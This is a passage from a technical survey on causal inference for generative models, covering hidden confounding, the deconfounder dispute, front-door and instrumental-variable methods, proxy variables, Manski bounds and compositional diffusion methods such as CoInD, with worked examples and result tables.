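The argument is that a confounder affecting several conditions makes them correlated, so if the conditions are independent once z is known, z must have captured every such confounder. A confounder that affects only one condition creates no such correlation, so researchers have to record every confounder of that type.

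D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed that this is not enough. The conditions can reveal how u affects them, but not how u affects x. To see this, extend the dose example to three drugs. Doctors set each dose as before, with separate noise, and fatigue is

x = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + 2u + noise

where the noise again has variance 1. Patients with given doses have an average severity of (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/4. Their average fatigue is therefore 1.5 times the sum of the doses, and its variance is 2. Now suppose instead that severity has no effect on fatigue, that each drug adds 1.5 units per unit of dose, and that the noise has variance 2. The joint distribution of doses and fatigue is the same, and so is the factor model of the doses. A perfect factor model therefore cannot tell us whether the causal slope is 1 or 1.5.

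In D'Amour's linear example, the recorded data were compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects almost twice as large as the true ones. Adding conditions does not always narrow this range. If each condition's influence shrinks as more are added, keeping the outcome's variance stable, the range can remain just as wide relative to the effects.

D'Amour also proved that, without restrictions on the form of p(x|c,u), the interventional distribution p(x|do(c)) is not identifiable unless it equals the observational distribution p(x|c). This holds even if the factor model is unique and recovers the joint distribution of u and c exactly. When the conditions leave some doubt about u, a model in which u has no effect on x once c is known always fits the records perfectly, as in the "calendar has no effect" column above. In that model, p(x|do(c)) equals p(x|c), so if the true interventional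 distribution is different, at least two interventional distributions are consistent with the records.

With very many conditions, we may be able to infer u with certainty, but then positivity fails. For example, if we can always tell from temperature, beach visits and museum queues whether a day is a holiday, then no workday has the same combination of values as a holiday. The archive therefore contains no evidence about traffic on a workday with a holiday's combination.

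In a simulation with 15,000 records, D'Amour added a weak penalty to the fit that would normally make little difference. By changing the penalty, he could move the estimated effect almost anywhere in the range the data allowed. The penalty had little influence once he added two proxies, which are further variables affected by u.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen raised related objections in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). One example has two independent conditions and a coin toss unrelated to anything else. The conditions are independent given the coin toss, so the toss meets the requirement for z, but adjusting for it cannot remove any confounding.

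Wang and Blei (2020) replied in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* that such examples break the method's assumptions, which they restated more precisely. The first assumption is that some variable accounts for the dependence among the conditions, contains no information that concerns only one condition, and, together with the recorded covariates, removes all confounding. The second is that a single function of the conditions determines every variable that accounts for their dependence in this way. The coin toss fails the second assumption because nobody could calculate its result from the conditions.

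In an April 2020 update, the critics accepted that these assumptions are enough for a factor model to control for confounding, but said the assumptions create new problems for the original theorems. Wang and Blei acknowledge that if the conditions determine z, positivity fails for the full set of conditions, which is the difficulty D'Amour had identified, and that their theorems therefore need further technical assumptions. One way around this difficulty is to restrict how the outcome may depend on the conditions and z, but Imai and Jiang warn in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) that such restrictions may severely limit the method's use.

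After the dispute, the deconfounder had a narrower role than its first presentation suggested. Wang and Blei call it "not a turnkey solution" and say that researchers should still try to measure confounders. They also advised against using it when the conditions influence one another, as in a time series, in an earlier reply to critics, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019). That would rule out many of the conditions for which Xia and colleagues designed CaTSG. D'Amour remained sceptical of the deconfounder's point estimates in a later *Comment* (2019), but thought the idea could help researchers explore how far hidden confounding might change a result.

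### What groups in the data can reveal

Methods for training classifiers have a similar limit. Some divide the training data into environments where a spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees, then train a classifier to use only features that predict the label equally well in every environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) uses a reference model to find this division. The contrast between environments is greatest if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, such as the colour of a digit. If the model also uses the digit's shape, the division may still work but is not guaranteed to. The choice of reference model therefore introduces outside knowledge about which feature is spurious.

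Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that learning such stable features from undivided data is impossible without additional information or assumptions. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) explains why for graphs, such as molecules, by showing that a mixture of two environments with different strengths of spurious correlation can look exactly like one environment with the average strength. In its experiments, two methods for inferring environments did worse than ordinary training.

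A generator's data often contain more detail than a single label, which can reveal hidden groups. Suppose the archive records traffic hour by hour, and traffic peaks in the morning only on days when the school is open. A latent variable model could then sort the days into two groups almost perfectly, and estimate how common each group is and what traffic is like within it at each temperature.

Inferring the groups would still not show why they are related to temperature. The school may be closed on most hot days because the holidays fall in summer, or because the city shuts schools in hot weather. In the second case, adjusting for the inferred closures would remove a real effect of heat, just as adjusting for recorded ones would. CaTSG's causal graph excludes this case by assuming that the environment influences the condition and not the reverse.

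## Extra variables, causal graphs and bounds

Data on c and x alone are not enough to determine how much of their correlation comes from a hidden common cause u. Adding data on another variable sometimes makes this possible, even if u is never observed. Under the test in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026), p(x|do(c)) is identifiable if it is the same in every causal model that has the assumed graph and reproduces the distribution of the observed variables. An engineer can then estimate it without knowing which of these models is true. If it differs between models, the engineer needs further assumptions or has to accept a range of answers.

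Three kinds of variable can help. A mediator carries the effect of c to x, an instrument changes c but has no other connection to x, and a proxy is an observed trace of u.

### Mediators and the front-door formula

Suppose that the city issues heat warnings (m) on 80% of hot days and 10% of cool ones, looking only at the temperature. Suppose also that heat can affect traffic only by way of these warnings. The planner can then estimate the two halves of the effect separately:

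- **From temperature to warnings.** Nothing confounds c and m, so p(m|do(c)) = p(m|c).
- **From warnings to traffic.** The path m ← c ← u → x confounds m and x, but c is on record and blocks it. Back-door adjustment for c gives p(x|do(m)) = Σ_c′ p(x|m,c′) p(c′).

Joining the halves gives the front-door formula:

p(x|do(c)) = Σ_m p(m|c) Σ_c′ p(x|m,c′) p(c′)

In the traffic example, traffic is light on 74% of hot days and 26% of cool days, with or without a warning. The inner sum is therefore 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.5 for both values of m, so the formula returns 0.5 at either temperature. This is the correct answer, and the planner can calculate it without the calendar.

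The assumption most likely to fail is that the whole effect passes through m. If the calendar had no effect and heat itself cleared the roads, the records of temperature, warnings and traffic could be exactly the same. The formula would still return 0.5, but the correct probability on hot days would be 0.74.

### Chaining conditional generators

*Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand* (Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu, 2024) applies the front-door formula to a model that writes medical reports from X-rays. The condition c is the X-ray, m is the diagnosis and x is the report. The hospital is the hidden common cause, because it affects both the artefacts in the X-ray and the style of the report. A generator trained on pairs of X-rays and reports links the artefacts to the style, and may do worse at a new hospital.

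Nobody can sum over all possible X-rays, but sampling avoids the sum:

1. Train one generator to produce a diagnosis from an X-ray.
2. Train a second to produce X-rays without any condition.
3. Train a third to produce a report from an X-ray and a diagnosis together.
4. Give the requested X-ray to the first generator and draw a diagnosis m.
5. Draw an unrelated X-ray c′ from the second generator, and give m and c′ to the third.

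The artefacts in c′ point to a random hospital, so the writing style follows the overall mix of hospitals, and only the diagnosis depends on the requested scan.

In this procedure, the third generator must produce reports for mismatched inputs, such as a scan of healthy lungs with a diagnosis of pneumonia. If doctors' diagnoses follow the scans closely, the records contain almost no such pairs. The front-door formula has its own positivity requirement, and a mediator that is good for medical purposes may be a poor one here.

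ID-GEN, the general method in the paper, covers any causal graph. It follows an earlier algorithm by Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, called ID, which decides whether an interventional distribution is identifiable and, if so, expresses it in terms of the observed distribution. Where ID would look up a probability table, ID-GEN trains a generator. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. Drop every variable that cannot influence the target.
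2. Remove the variables being set, and divide the rest into groups whose members are linked by hidden common causes. Treat each group as a separate problem in which someone sets everything outside the group.
3. If a group shares no hidden cause with the variables being set, setting them is equivalent to conditioning on them. Train a generator for each member of the group, given the variables that precede it.
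4. If the group belonged to a larger group before the removal, simulate part of the intervention first. Train generators for that part, use them to create an artificial dataset, and continue with the new data.
5. If hidden causes link everything that remains, including the variables being set, stop and report that the answer is not identifiable.
6. Connect the generators, so that each output goes wherever another generator needs it, and run them in causal order.

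An archive with only temperature and traffic fails at step 5, because the hidden calendar links the two directly.

The generators can only be connected at the end because groups can depend on each other. One group may contain w₁ and x and take w₂ as input, while another contains only w₂ and takes w₁ as input. Neither group can produce complete samples before the other. Once the individual generators are connected, they can run in the order w₁, w₂, x.

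Rahman and colleagues prove that this procedure can sample from every identifiable interventional distribution. The proof assumes a correct graph, a positive probability for every combination of values, and generators that have learned their distributions perfectly. Strong classifier-free guidance would break the last assumption. Errors can also build up because some generators train on the output of others.

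The main test uses images of coloured digits in the chain w₁ → w₂ → c → x. The variables w₁, c and x are images, and w₂ is a pair of numbers that encodes a digit and a colour. One hidden cause gives w₁ and x the same colour, and another gives w₁ and c the same stroke thickness. Although c passes only its digit to x, the colours of c and x are correlated through the chain.

Ordinary adjustment cannot remove this correlation. Adjusting for w₁ or w₂ blocks the path through the chain, but it also makes the two hidden causes correlated, because w₁ is a common effect of both and w₂ depends on w₁. ID-GEN instead trains a diffusion model to generate c and x from w₁ and w₂, then uses it to create a dataset in which w₂ is independent of w₁. Nothing confounds c and x in that dataset, so a second diffusion model can learn from it to generate x from c and w₂.

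When c is a red digit, x should have each of the six colours equally often. The table shows each colour's share and the total variation distance from the correct distribution. DCM is a diffusion-based causal model that assumes no hidden confounders.

| Colour of x | Correct | Conditional diffusion | DCM | ID-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Green | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
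| Blue | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Yellow | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Magenta | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Cyan | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The paper's own distances are twice as large because it does not halve the sum of the differences. ID-GEN removed about half of the conditional model's error. Its images were also closer to real ones as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which was 26 for the digit 3 and 23 for the digit 5, compared with 51 and 41 for the conditional model. A fourth method, which trained adversarial networks jointly, blended colours so badly that the researchers did not classify the colours.

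Rahman and colleagues also used ID-GEN to audit two existing models that turn photographs of men into photographs of women. One of them, EGSDE, added lipstick to 82% of the pictures and heavy makeup to 69%, but it also made 25% of them look young. They attribute the younger look to a spurious correlation between sex and age in the training photographs. That conclusion depends on their causal graph, which ID-GEN takes as given. In future work, they aim to relax the need for a known graph and to handle "soft" interventions, which change how c arises without fixing its value.

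### Instruments

An instrument z influences c, shares no hidden cause with x, and affects x only through c. In the dose example, suppose half of all hospitals, chosen by coin toss, raise every dose by one unit. Average fatigue in those hospitals is then one unit higher than elsewhere, so the causal slope is 1. If the rival explanation of the original records were true, with no confounding and a slope of 2, average fatigue would be two units higher.

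The weak point is the requirement that z affect x only through c, known as the exclusion restriction. If the selected hospitals also introduced extra check-ups that reduced fatigue by 0.5, the planner would estimate a slope of 0.5. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the hospitals had raised doses by only 0.1, fatigue would have changed by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the estimated slope would be −4. Holovchak, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method*, point out that the restriction cannot be tested with observational data, because the hidden variables are not measured.

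Their method, DIV, uses an instrument to train a generator. It has two networks:

c = g(z, η_c)

x = f(c, η_x)

The noise terms η_c and η_x share a random component that represents the confounder. Training matches the distribution of generated pairs (c, x) to that of recorded pairs at each value of z. The loss is the average distance between generated and recorded pairs, minus half the average distance between two generated pairs, and it is lowest when the distributions agree. To sample from p(x|do(c)), DIV skips the first network, draws a fresh η_x and computes f(c, η_x). As with u in back-door adjustment, η_x then follows its overall distribution rather than its distribution among cases with this c.

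Matching the records is enough only under further assumptions. For a general f, Holovchak and colleagues assume that g always rises or always falls with its noise, and that every value of this noise can occur at every c. The coin toss in the dose example violates the second assumption, because a patient whose noise term is −2 could receive a dose of 5 only if the instrument added seven units, and it adds at most one. The general guarantee therefore requires an instrument that can move c across its whole range, and it covers only conditions that occur in the records.

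Restricting f relaxes this requirement. In one example, a single yes-or-no instrument affects two treatments, each with a linear effect on the outcome. The standard method, two-stage least squares, uses only the treatments' averages and cannot separate their effects. A model of the full distribution can separate them if the instrument changes the shapes of the treatment distributions rather than only shifting them.

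Other researchers have begun to combine instruments with larger generative models. *Conditional Diffusion for Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression* (2026) uses a diffusion model to learn a distribution conditional on the instrument. *BGM-IV* (2026) compresses many recorded characteristics into a few latent blocks with different causal roles. Better networks help to fit the distributions, but they don't affect whether the exclusion restriction holds.

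### Proxies of the confounder

Suppose the city has no calendar, but the school canteen recorded which days it sold no meals (w = 1). This happened on 90% of holidays and 10% of workdays. If the planner adjusts for w as though it were the calendar, the estimated probability of light traffic on hot days falls from 0.74 to 0.65. It does not reach 0.5 because the canteen record misclassifies a tenth of the days.

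A second proxy can correct for these mistakes without anyone knowing how common they are. Let z = 1 on days when the school's website had few visitors, which again means 90% of holidays and 10% of workdays. Given the calendar, the two records err independently. The hot days then look like this:

| Hot days | No canteen meals | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Few website visitors | 0.89 | 0.793 |
| Many website visitors | 0.50 | 0.500 |

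The planner looks for a score h(w) whose average equals the share of light traffic in both rows. The solution is h(1) = 0.875 and h(0) = 0.125. The canteen sold no meals on half of the days in the archive, so h averages 0.5 over the whole archive, which is the correct value of p(x|do(c)).

The function h is called a bridge function. Its average is 0.8 on holidays and 0.2 on workdays, so it stands in for the unknown p(x|c,u). The second proxy is needed only to find h.

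The method fails if the heat closes the canteen, if the website affects traffic, or if a power cut disturbs both records. It also requires completeness, which means that the proxies carry enough information about u. If strike days were a third kind of day with their own traffic, a canteen record with two values could not in general distinguish all three kinds. *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* notes that neither completeness nor the assumption that both proxies are related to u can be tested on data. Completeness is probably the hardest condition to defend, because it concerns how much an unobserved variable can vary.

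In *DeCaFlow*, Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues (2025) use proxies in a generator. Their model combines an encoder that infers the hidden confounders with causal normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn noise into data following a causal graph. Engineers supply the graph and train the model once per dataset. The model can then estimate any identifiable effect of an intervention, using proxies where the graph alone is insufficient. The paper also proves that a counterfactual is identifiable whenever the corresponding interventional distribution is.

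Like other latent variable models, DeCaFlow can fit the records with a confounder that doesn't match the real one. This doesn't change its answer if the graph is right and the fit is perfect, because identifiability means that all such models give the same answer.

Almodóvar and colleagues report that DeCaFlow outperformed existing methods across hundreds of causal questions on Ecoli70, a dataset with tens of observed variables and three independent hidden confounders. DeCaFlow handles only continuous variables, so it would not cover the binary traffic example. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) describes DeCaFlow as building on the deconfounder framework, but DeCaFlow also requires users to specify which variables each hidden cause affects.

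### What the records allow without extra variables

When there is no mediator, instrument or proxy, the records still exclude some answers. The economist Charles Manski published the simplest limits in 1990. Every day would have had some amount of traffic if it had been hot. The archive shows this amount for the days that were hot, and says nothing about the others. At one extreme, none of the other days would have had light traffic, and at the other extreme, all of them would:

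p(x,c) ≤ p(x|do(c)) ≤ p(x,c) + 1 − p(c)

Two causal models reach these limits while agreeing on every record. In both, the hidden u decides a day's temperature and also how its traffic would respond to heat:

| Days in the archive | Number | Light if set to hot, model A | Light if set to hot, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, light traffic | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Hot, heavy traffic | 130 | 0 | 0 |
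| Cool, light traffic | 130 | 130 | 0 |
| Cool, heavy traffic | 370 | 370 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 370 |

The probability of light traffic therefore lies between 0.37 and 0.87 with the temperature set to hot, and between 0.13 and 0.63 with it set to cool. The effect of heat lies between −0.26 and 0.74. With two conditions, the interval for the effect always has width 1 and contains zero, so Manski's bounds alone can never establish that c has an effect.

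The interval for a single condition has width 1 − p(c), so it excludes almost nothing when the condition is rare. It also always contains p(x|c), the distribution an ordinary conditional generator learns, so an estimate within the bounds is not evidence that a method has removed confounding. A valid instrument z can narrow the range, because it gives an interval for each value of z and the correct value lies in all of them.

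Another option is to assume a strength of confounding and compute the causal effect it implies. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) transforms the condition and the outcome into two normal variables with an assumed correlation ρ, and trains a flow for each chosen ρ, which produces a curve of causal effect against ρ. In the dose example, ρ = 0 gives a slope of 2, ρ = 0.63 gives the true slope of 1, and ρ = 0.85 gives no effect. Every point on the curve fits the records equally well, but a doctor may be able to judge whether a correlation of 0.85 is plausible.

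### Generating several admissible answers

Manski's bounds limit one number at a time, such as the share of blue backgrounds, but producing images requires a generator. Chen and colleagues designed their cluster model, CAUVADE, to produce several generators that fit the same records but respond differently to interventions. The main experiments use eight clusters, and continuous noise accounts for the remaining variation. To generate an image, the model draws a cluster from the overall distribution, sets c and decodes the result.

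The loss rewards uncertainty about an image's cluster through the term −γH, where H is the average entropy of the cluster probabilities that an encoder gives each training image. The researchers train one model for each entropy weight γ and keep the models that still fit the data. They acknowledge that γ, unlike ρ, does not measure the strength of confounding.

CAUVADE is compared with the Augmented Neural Causal Model (ANCM), a 2024 method for editing images when there are hidden confounders. ANCM needs a causal graph and labels for every attribute in it, whereas CAUVADE needs labels only for c.

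In the coloured-digit test, the hidden confounder u is 1 for 40% of images. The background is blue if the digit and u differ, so setting the digit to 1 should give a blue background in 60% of images. But the digit is more likely to be 1 when u = 0, so 78% of the images in the data that show a 1 have a blue background. In the CelebA test, c is the label "young", the outcome is heavy makeup and the hidden confounder is the label "attractive". The researchers created the confounding by resampling the photographs, so the correct values describe this constructed dataset and not any real effect of age.

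| Share with blue background or heavy makeup | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Not young | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, p(x\|do(c)) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Confounded data, p(x\|c) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial network | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Diffusion model | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ANCM | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
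| CAUVADE, four values of γ | 0.49–0.72 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.40–0.57 | 0.39–0.51 |
| Manski's bounds | 0.28–0.82 | 0.42–0.88 | 0.26–0.73 | 0.14–0.67 |

The three standard generators reproduce the confounded shares, and on CelebA they get the direction of the effect wrong. (The paper's prose describes the autoencoder's two digit estimates as nearly identical and says that ANCM distinguishes the digits. The figures show the reverse.)

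ANCM and CAUVADE come closer to 0.60 for the digit 1, but they underestimate the effect of changing the digit. Changing it from 0 to 1 should raise the share of blue by 20 percentage points. ANCM raises it by 4, and CAUVADE by between 2 and 11, depending on γ. The autoencoder happens to get the difference right because both its shares are about 20 points too high.

CAUVADE's predictions cover 63% of the permitted range for the digit 1 and 43% for the digit 0. In two of the four columns, the correct value lies outside the range of its predictions. The predictions do not steadily approach the truth as γ rises, and the largest γ gave the worst prediction for both digits. The spread of the predictions also depends on the number of clusters. For the digit 0, the predictions within the bounds spanned 0.17 with two clusters, 0.35 with four and 0.22 with six. A user who measured causal uncertainty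 by the spread of the samples would underestimate it. Chen and colleagues do not promise full coverage, and say that finding the full range remains an open question.

The training objective is another reason for caution. Its reconstruction and regularisation terms, if equally weighted, form a lower bound on the model's own log p(x|do(c)), and training is meant to raise this bound on the recorded pairs. However, the distribution that fits those pairs best is p(x|c), which is the same difficulty that Israel and colleagues found in joint training. CAUVADE's other terms and unequal weights move the model away from p(x|c), but not specifically towards the correct distribution. Chen and colleagues call the loss a surrogate and check the fit to the data separately.

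Staying within Manski's bounds is weak evidence that a prediction is accurate. In a variant with four digits and three colours, the correct shares of blue were 54%, 28%, 18% and 32%. With γ = 1, CAUVADE predicted about 25% blue for every digit, and its shares of green and red also hardly varied between digits. All twelve predictions were still within the bounds.

The chest X-ray experiment used pneumonia as the condition and confounded it with the patient's age and the direction of the scan. The FID between generated images and an unconfounded reference set averaged 284 for CAUVADE over three values of γ, compared with 355 for the autoencoder and 408 for ANCM. FID measures the overall resemblance between sets of images, so sharper images could produce this improvement without any change in the confounding. A direct test would compare the ages and scan directions in the generated images with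 those in the reference set.

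## New combinations of familiar attributes

A condition often has several parts. A prompt may name an object and its colour, and a biologist may specify a cell type and a drug. A generator may have seen each part many times but never the two together. In the causal graph that Gaudi and colleagues use, the attributes c₁ and c₂ both affect the image x and vary independently in the world. In the training data, however, a hidden u links them:

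c₁ ← u → c₂, with c₁ → x and c₂ → x

Gaudi and colleagues count sample selection as a form of u, which is the loose sense of "confounding".

In this graph, u affects the image only through the attributes, so p(x|c₁,c₂) is the correct target when the user specifies both, though the training data may contain no examples of that combination. If the user specifies only c₁, the other attribute acts as the confounder, and the model weights its values by p(c₂|c₁) from the training data instead of p(c₂). For this reason, *Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) defines spuriousness in generators by how faithfully they compose attributes.

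### Two ways to request a pair

The main test uses Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, and three kinds of training data:

- **Even coverage.** All 100 pairs are equally common.
- **Uneven coverage.** All pairs occur, but each digit has one of its two favoured colours about half of the time.
- **Partial coverage.** Each digit occurs only in its two favoured colours, except for the 9, which has just one. Only 19 pairs occur.

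A user can request a green 4 directly, by giving the network both attributes at once. The alternative is to combine what the network has learned about fours with what it has learned about green. If digit and colour are independent given the image, then p(c₁,c₂|x) = p(c₁|x) p(c₂|x). By Bayes' rule, p(x|c₁,c₂) is then proportional to p(x|c₁) p(x|c₂) / p(x), or in terms of scores:

∇ log p(x|c₁,c₂) = ∇ log p(x|c₁) + ∇ log p(x|c₂) − ∇ log p(x)

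Composed GLIDE, from 2022, gets all three scores from one network trained to work with either attribute missing. LACE, from 2021, uses a separate model for each attribute. Combining scores also allows requests such as "a 4 that is not green", for which the sampler subtracts the score for green and adds the unconditional score.

Gaudi and colleagues used a classifier to check whether each generated image had the requested digit and colour. Under partial coverage, they requested only missing pairs:

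| Training coverage | Correct when requested directly | Correct when combined |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.98% | 98.15% |
| Uneven | 99.98% | 86.10% |
| Partial | 33.14% | 7.40% |

Even for missing pairs, a third of the images were correct when the pair was requested directly, so the network had learned something about combining attributes. Combining the scores also works less well because the target is wrong. Under partial coverage, the network learns "4" from fours in two colours and each colour from one or two digits, and no training image has both attributes of a missing pair.

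A two-dimensional example in the paper shows what goes wrong. Each attribute is −1 or +1 and sets the centre of one coordinate of x, with Gaussian noise around it. The training data contain the pairs (−1,−1), (+1,−1) and (−1,+1), and the user wants (+1,+1). All training examples with c₁ = +1 are centred on (+1,−1), and all those with c₂ = +1 are centred on (−1,+1). Combining these two scores produces samples roughly halfway between the two centres. But the three observed pairs contain enough information to find the right place:

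(+1,−1) + (−1,+1) − (−1,−1) = (+1,+1)

The score of a Gaussian is its centre minus x, divided by the variance. Adding and subtracting the scores of the three observed pairs in the same way therefore gives exactly the score of the missing pair.

### Training the attributes to be independent

Gaudi and colleagues' method, CoInD, trains the network so that its scores for single attributes can be combined in this way. The aim is to bring the combined distribution close to the true p(x|c₁,c₂), as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. By the triangle inequality, this distance is at most the sum of two others:

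1. the distance from the true p(x|c₁,c₂) to the one the network has learned;
2. the distance from the learned p(x|c₁,c₂) to the combination of the learned single-attribute distributions.

Under certain conditions, each is at most a constant times the root-mean-square difference between the corresponding scores. The usual training loss controls the first distance. The second requires a new penalty:

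L_CI = E ‖s(x,c₁,c₂) − s(x,c₁) − s(x,c₂) + s(x)‖²

where s is the network's score. The penalty is zero when the formula for combining scores holds exactly. CoInD minimises the usual loss plus λ times this penalty. If there are more than two attributes, it picks two at random for each example, although independence within every pair does not in general make all the attributes jointly independent.

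The weight λ must not be too large, because a network can remove the penalty by ignoring its condition, which makes all four scores equal. Gaudi and colleagues suggest choosing λ so that the two parts of the loss have gradients of similar size.

The bound guarantees nothing about missing pairs, because both averages are over the training data. CoInD can help with a missing pair only if scores add up as in the Gaussian example and the observed pairs connect all the values. Under partial coverage, the connection can be very indirect. For example, the digit 9 occurs only in the last colour, and the first colour occurs only with the digit 0. Working out the score for a 9 in the first colour would take all 19 observed pairs, so small errors could accumulate.

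CoInD nevertheless improved the combined results considerably:

| Correct when combined | Even | Uneven | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | 96.40% | 82.61% | 10.85% |
| Composed GLIDE | 98.15% | 86.10% | 7.40% |
| CoInD | 99.99% | 99.95% | 52.38% |

The 52.38% is an average over missing pairs, some of which succeeded more than 90% of the time and others almost never. Direct requests for missing pairs also improved, from 33.14% to 68.82%, so they remained more reliable than combining attributes. The exact form of the loss matters too. When Gaudi and colleagues minimised the bound itself, which contains square roots, the combined result under partial coverage was only 23.44%.

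In another test, CoInD and Composed GLIDE generated 4s with no colour specified, after training with uneven coverage. The entropy of the colours was 2.63 bits for CoInD and 1.71 bits for Composed GLIDE, compared with about 3 bits for the 4s in the training data and 3.32 bits if all ten colours were equally common. Composed GLIDE had therefore exaggerated the correlation between digit and colour, and CoInD only partly corrected this.

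On Shapes3D, a set of simple scenes with six attributes, CoInD produced 91.10% of the missing combinations correctly, compared with 62.07% for LACE and 51.56% for Composed GLIDE. An ordinary diffusion model did better than all three, getting 95.88% right when the researchers requested the combinations directly. Most of the difficulty on this dataset therefore came from combining the scores rather than from the missing data.

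Real photographs were much harder. Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from CelebA and then requested them. The last column gives the FID between the combined samples and real photographs of smiling men, where lower is better:

| | Requested directly | Combined | FID, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | not tested | 24.20% | 80.40 |
| Composed GLIDE | 2.51% | 10.55% | 95.41 |
| CoInD | 8.63% | 8.79% | 43.76 |

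CoInD failed more than 90% of the time in both cases, and LACE did best on the combined task. CoInD's lower FID means its faces were closer overall to photographs of smiling men, but convincing pictures of unsmiling men could also produce a lower FID.

CoInD's benefit was clearest when the researchers increased the weight on "smile". Composed GLIDE also added long hair and earrings, because every smiling person in its training data was a woman. CoInD strengthened the smile without adding either.

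Gaudi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same photographs. CoInD raised the model's success rate at combining "smiling" and "male" from 14.19% to 49.15%, while its success rate on direct requests barely changed, from 56.57% to 58.57%. The original model had almost certainly seen smiling men, so this experiment tests control over attributes more than the ability to produce an unseen pair.

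CoInD needs a fixed list of attributes and a label for each one. Adding a new value requires retraining, so the method does not extend easily to open-ended prompts.

### When the attributes are not independent

The formula for combining scores assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. This is surprising because an image is a common effect of its attributes, and conditioning on a common effect usually creates a correlation between its causes. Gaudi and colleagues justify the assumption by also assuming that every attribute can be determined from the image. If a picture clearly shows a green 4, knowing its colour tells us nothing more about the digit.

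For clear images, the assumption therefore holds even in confounded data. But a diffusion model also works with noisy images, which contain much less information about the attributes. Pure noise contains none, so digit and colour are as strongly correlated given the noise as they are in the training data. The formula goes wrong on these noisy images for pairs that occur in training. Noise can also create some dependence when coverage is even, if the attributes affect the same pixels. This may be partly why combining scores was slightly less accurate than direct requests even then.

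The assumption fails more seriously when the condition cannot be determined from the data. Suppose either a holiday or a petrol shortage reduces traffic. On a day with light traffic, learning that there was no petrol shortage makes a holiday more likely.

CoInD's graph also rules out one attribute causing another, as age causes grey hair. If the user specifies both attributes, the target is still p(x|c₁,c₂). But if the user asks only for an old person, grey hair should be common. A model that treated age and hair colour as independent would give old people the hair colours of the whole population. This is the same mistake as adjusting for early school closures when the heat caused them.

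*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of confounding between two attributes that has the same limitation. The measure compares p(c₁|c₂) with p(c₁|do(c₂)), makes the same comparison in the other direction, and adds the results. If neither attribute affects the other, p(c₁|do(c₂)) equals p(c₁), and the measure is twice the mutual information between the attributes. For the coloured digits, it is zero with even coverage, about 0.6 bits with uneven coverage and nearly 5 bits with partial coverage. Age does affect grey hair, so replacing p(c₁|do(c₂)) with p(c₁) there would count a real effect as confounding.

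### Models that learn to combine

Some diffusion models learn to combine conditions without a special penalty. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) studies this with CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes containing simple objects. The condition gives the objects' locations, and the model is tested on whether it can place more objects than any training image contained, so that each location is familiar but the combination is new.

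Three models had the same architecture and training images, and differed only in how they received the condition:

- **Full grid.** A 16 × 16 grid marks the location of every object.
- **Single mark.** The same grid marks only one object, chosen at random.
- **List.** The coordinates of every object appear in randomly chosen slots of a list.

The table shows the largest number of objects each model could handle. Two further models, labelled "local", are modified versions of the ones that failed:

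| Objects per training image | Full grid | Single mark | List | Single mark, local | List, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | not tested |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 | not tested |

The standard is lenient. A model passes at a given number if at least half of its images contain that many objects and at least 90% are missing no more than two. Some entries seem generous even by this standard. For example, only 43% of the local list model's images at nine locations have nine or more objects.

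The full-grid and list models received the same information about the training images, which contained at most three objects, but only the full-grid model could place seven. Whether a network learns to combine conditions can therefore depend on how they are encoded.

Bradley's explanation is that the successful model had learned a local score. The score at each pixel depended only on certain other pixels and on the conditions relevant to them. Suppose that the image divides into separate areas M_j, each with its own condition c_j, plus a background b. If the areas are independent of one another, then

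p(x|c₁,…,c_n) = p(x_b) Π_j p(x_Mj|c_j)

where c_j may also be empty. Bradley proves that a distribution has this form exactly when the score in each area depends only on that area's pixels and condition. The proof has two halves:

- **From areas to local scores.** Gaussian noise affects each pixel separately, so the areas remain independent at every noise level. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. At any pixel, the gradient is zero for every term except the one for that pixel's area.
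- **From local scores to areas.** If the score in one area does not change with the pixels in another, the log-density has no term that involves both. It is therefore a sum over areas, and the density is a product.

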